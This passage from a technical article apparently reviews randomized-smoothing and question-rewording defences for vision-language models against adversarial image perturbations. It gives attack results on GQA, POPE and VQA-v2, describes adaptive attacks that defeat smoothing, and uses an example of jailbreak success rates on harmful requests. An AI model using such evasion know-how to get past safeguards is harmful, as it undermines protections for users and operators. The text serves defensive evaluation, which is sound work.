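| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
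| | 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| | 0.16 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL3.5, GQA | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

GQA consists of general questions about photographs, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are present. At the higher noise level, smoothing looks like an almost complete defence against static images, which lowered the score by no more than 0.034, but the adaptive attack brought every score far below chance. LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.143 on GQA when attacked without smoothing, so smoothing gave it almost no protection against the adaptive attack.

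According to the paper, smoothing restored scores under the static attack to above a floor, which is roughly the score someone could get by guessing from the wording of the answer alone. This holds in four of the five rows, but on POPE with a $\sigma$ of 0.08, the score of 0.513 is below the floor of 0.597.

The researchers didn't run the adaptive attack on the other two models in the study, Molmo2 and Gemma-3, and they limit their conclusion to the combinations they tested. The result also concerns confidence scores, with less noise than in the captioning tests, so it doesn't show that the smoothed LLaVA would fail to caption images under a similar attack. But it's a good reason not to treat the 65% as a worst case until someone has tried such an attack on captioning.

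A related defence has no certificate but held up better. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and uses a language model to reword the question, split it into simpler ones and combine the answers. On LLaVA-1.5, with pixel changes of up to 2 out of 255, accuracy on the VQA-v2 question set was 45% without the defence and 75% with it. Attacks that averaged over the rewordings, the simpler questions or both lowered this to between 70% and 74%. Strangely, averaging over both was the least effective, so the attacks may not have searched very well for damaging pixel changes.

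### What a smoothing test should report

A reader needs to know how the tester sorted sentences into classes, including the sorter's instructions, any similarity cut-off and the sorter's error rate in each direction. Encoder smoothing has no vote, so the reader instead needs to know the rule for judging the final answer.

A report should give the noise level and number of copies separately for the certificate and the attack test. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 copies to certify representations and eight to write captions, so the two sets of results took quite different amounts of computation. The clean control should use the same noise and number of copies as the attack test.

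An evaluation should count abstentions separately and state what the service does after one. Suppose a smoothed model receives 100 attacked images with harmful requests, refuses 60, complies with 25 and abstains on 15. If the service treats abstentions as refusals, the ASR is 25%. If it falls back on the unsmoothed model, the ASR could be as high as 40%.

Evaluators should describe the attacker more precisely than "white-box". They should specify whether the attack used gradients through the noise, the denoiser and any sorter, how many noise draws it averaged at each step, and whether the final test used new draws. They should also report the L2 norm of each final perturbation, so that readers can see which ones the certificate covers.
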